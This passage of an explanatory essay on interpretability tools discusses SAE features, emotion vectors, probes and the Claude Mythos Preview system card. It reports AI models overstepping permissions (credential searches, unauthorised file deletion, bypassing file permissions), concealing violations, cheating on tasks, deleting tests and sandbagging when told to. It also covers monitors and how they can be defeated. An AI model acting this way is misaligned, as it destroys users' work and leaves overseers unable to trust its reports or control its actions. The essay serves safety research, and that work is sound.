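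Wang and colleagues also said that SAEs let them make faster progress than simpler methods based on steering vectors. This is a success for SAEs in the kind of open-ended search where their defenders expected them to do well. But the team acknowledges that the search was fairly easy, since they already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it at will, and were comparing a model before and after a short finetuning run.

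### The tools in the Mythos Preview system card

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. To assess the model, the team combined SAE features, persona vectors, emotion vectors and an activation verbaliser, a tool that puts activations into words. They made the emotion vectors by contrasting activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions. Most of the episodes below come from early versions of the model.

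| Episode | Tools | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a running program's memory for login credentials | SAE features, verbaliser | Features for security risks and unsafe code were active |
| Destructive commands, such as deleting files without permission | Emotion and persona vectors, for measurement and steering | "Peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors made destruction more likely |
| Getting around file permissions with code that then erased itself | SAE features, verbaliser | Features for manipulation and concealment were active |
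| Using a leaked answer and disguising it | SAE features, verbaliser | Features for avoiding suspicion were active |
| Failing at a task, then cheating | Emotion vectors | "Desperation" rose, then fell once the model found a shortcut |
| Deleting a test file against instructions | SAE features, verbaliser | Only the verbaliser mentioned a grader |

Anthropic also used SAE features to monitor training. The team chose features for concepts such as deception and cheating, then flagged transcripts on which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1%. In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for grading criteria. The monitoring looked for known concepts, and dense probes beat SAEs at that task in the DeepMind and MIT comparisons. Anthropic's account doesn't compare the features with probes, so it shows that SAE features can find worrying transcripts, but not that they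 find more than probes would.

In the last row of the table, one tool found something that another missed. The verbaliser's output mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens in that episode, but the team found no SAE feature for it. They suspected that their SAE was too small to have learned one. A missing feature is a failure of the SAE, and we can't tell from it whether the concept has a direction.

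The steering results were less straightforward than those for emergent misalignment. In the credentials episode, strengthening the feature for unsafe code made the model stop and refuse. Weakening it also reduced the search for credentials, because the model tried ordinary methods instead. In other episodes, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering suppressed it.

Anthropic's explanation is that such a feature represents both an action and its wrongness. Suppose the pull towards the action equals the steering strength α, and once α exceeds 2, a tendency to refuse pulls the other way with strength 2(α − 2). The net pull towards the action is then 1 at α = 1 and 2 at α = 2, but 0 at α = 4. A direction could therefore represent a feature well and still be a poor way to control behaviour.

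Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos 5 again reports that the model's internal activity indicates awareness that its actions are transgressive while it takes them. Detecting this representation does not by itself give a developer a safe way to change the behaviour.

### Emotions or situations

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions whether the emotion vectors measure anything like emotions. They may instead be proxies for the situations that people describe in emotional language. Stories about desperate characters are mostly about people running out of options, so a "desperation" vector may represent having few options left.

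Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, where the first measures how few options remain and the second measures how closely someone is watching. Stories about desperation differ from calm ones mainly in the first number, so the desperation vector is (1, 0). Adding this vector makes the model act as though it had run out of options, and it may start to cheat. The experiment can't show whether desperation or the lack of options caused the cheating. When the model hides a violation from someone who is watching, its activation might be (0, 1). The desperation reading would then be 0, and a monitor built on emotion vectors would miss the concealment.

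Peiris points to several results in the card that are hard to reconcile with the emotional account. Vectors for "paranoia" and "perfectionist" both made destructive actions less likely, although one is an emotion and the other a character trait. Negative emotion seemed to make destructive actions less likely, but it came before cheating. In one episode, the model failed to prove a statement, and its "satisfied" and "hopeful" readings rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris reads this as a change in the model's situation, from having no way forward to presenting finished work.

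In earlier Anthropic work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering towards desperation increased cheating without any sign of desperation in the text. Steering away from calm also increased cheating, but with visibly agitated text. Peiris takes the first result as evidence that desperation didn't cause the cheating. That doesn't follow, since an internal state could affect a decision without affecting the tone of the writing. Peiris later says the experiment changed the tone but not the behaviour, which is the reverse of the first result.

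The proposed cross-check is more persuasive than the argument for either side. As the table shows, Anthropic reported SAE features but not emotion vectors for the two episodes of concealment, and emotion vectors but not SAE features for the failed tasks. Peiris suggests filling in the gaps:

- Measure the emotion vectors during the concealment episodes. If they stay flat while the SAE's concealment features are active, something important lies outside what emotion vectors can detect.
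- Measure SAE features during the failed tasks, to see whether features for cheating become active before desperation rises.
- Compute the cosines between the concealment features and the emotion vectors. For the unsafe-code feature, the closest emotion vectors were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", at only 0.13.

A flat reading on the first test would be a good reason not to rely on emotion vectors to detect concealment. It wouldn't prove that situations drive the model's behaviour, because a model could have something like emotions and still conceal things without them. "Situation" is also so broad a category that almost any result could be made to fit one after the fact. A stronger test would vary the situation and the emotional language separately, for example with a calm character who has no options left.

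Either account could be true of a model whose concepts are all linear, since they disagree only about what the vectors represent. But the dispute shows another way for methods to fail together. If a monitor and a steering vector were made from the same stories, a mistake about what those stories have in common would affect both, even if the model stored desperation and lack of options along two separate directions.

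### Evaluation awareness

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Developers want a direction for evaluation awareness that they can both read and suppress. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tried to use one direction for both in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They derived directions from the difference between Llama 3.3 70B's average activations on contrasting examples about testing and deployment. The best general probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length.

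For the steering test, they instructed the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then measured how much of the lost accuracy each intervention restored:

recovery = (accuracy after steering − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6).

| Intervention | Recovery | Accuracy this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with the probe directions | Under 5% | Under 17.8% |
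| Best SAE feature | 25% | 26.4% |
| Telling the model in the prompt that it is deployed | 83% | 51.3% |

The probe directions could detect the distinction but barely affected the behaviour, much like the probes in AxBench. The SAE features appeared to work better, but steering with them may only have disrupted the model's deliberate wrong answers without restoring its knowledge. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A feature for Japanese emoticons had a recovery of 21.8%, which corresponds to the same accuracy.

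This failure doesn't rule out a single direction that both detects and steers. Nguyen and colleagues normalised the probe directions and tried strengths only up to 1, which may have been a very small push for a model of this size. The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o is a better example of such a direction.

Anthropic had somewhat more success with steering in the Mythos Preview card. The team suppressed three vectors related to evaluation awareness, each made from contrasting prompts, using a steering strength of one tenth the typical size of an activation. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. As the blog Astral Codex Ten points out, we can't tell from this whether the intervention removed 1% or all of the model's awareness of being tested, so even the higher rate of misbehaviour may be an underestimate.

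The team used a difference-in-means probe alongside the verbaliser to detect evaluation awareness. They found signs of it in 7.6% of the model's turns during behavioural audits, mostly without any mention of it in the text. In ordinary coding sessions, the verbaliser found signs in only about 0.3% of turns. The probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbaliser, so at least one of them must often have been wrong or have measured something else. The team was more confident in transcripts that both tools flagged. A transcript that neither tool flags is less reassuring, because some pressures can defeat several activation-based monitors at once.
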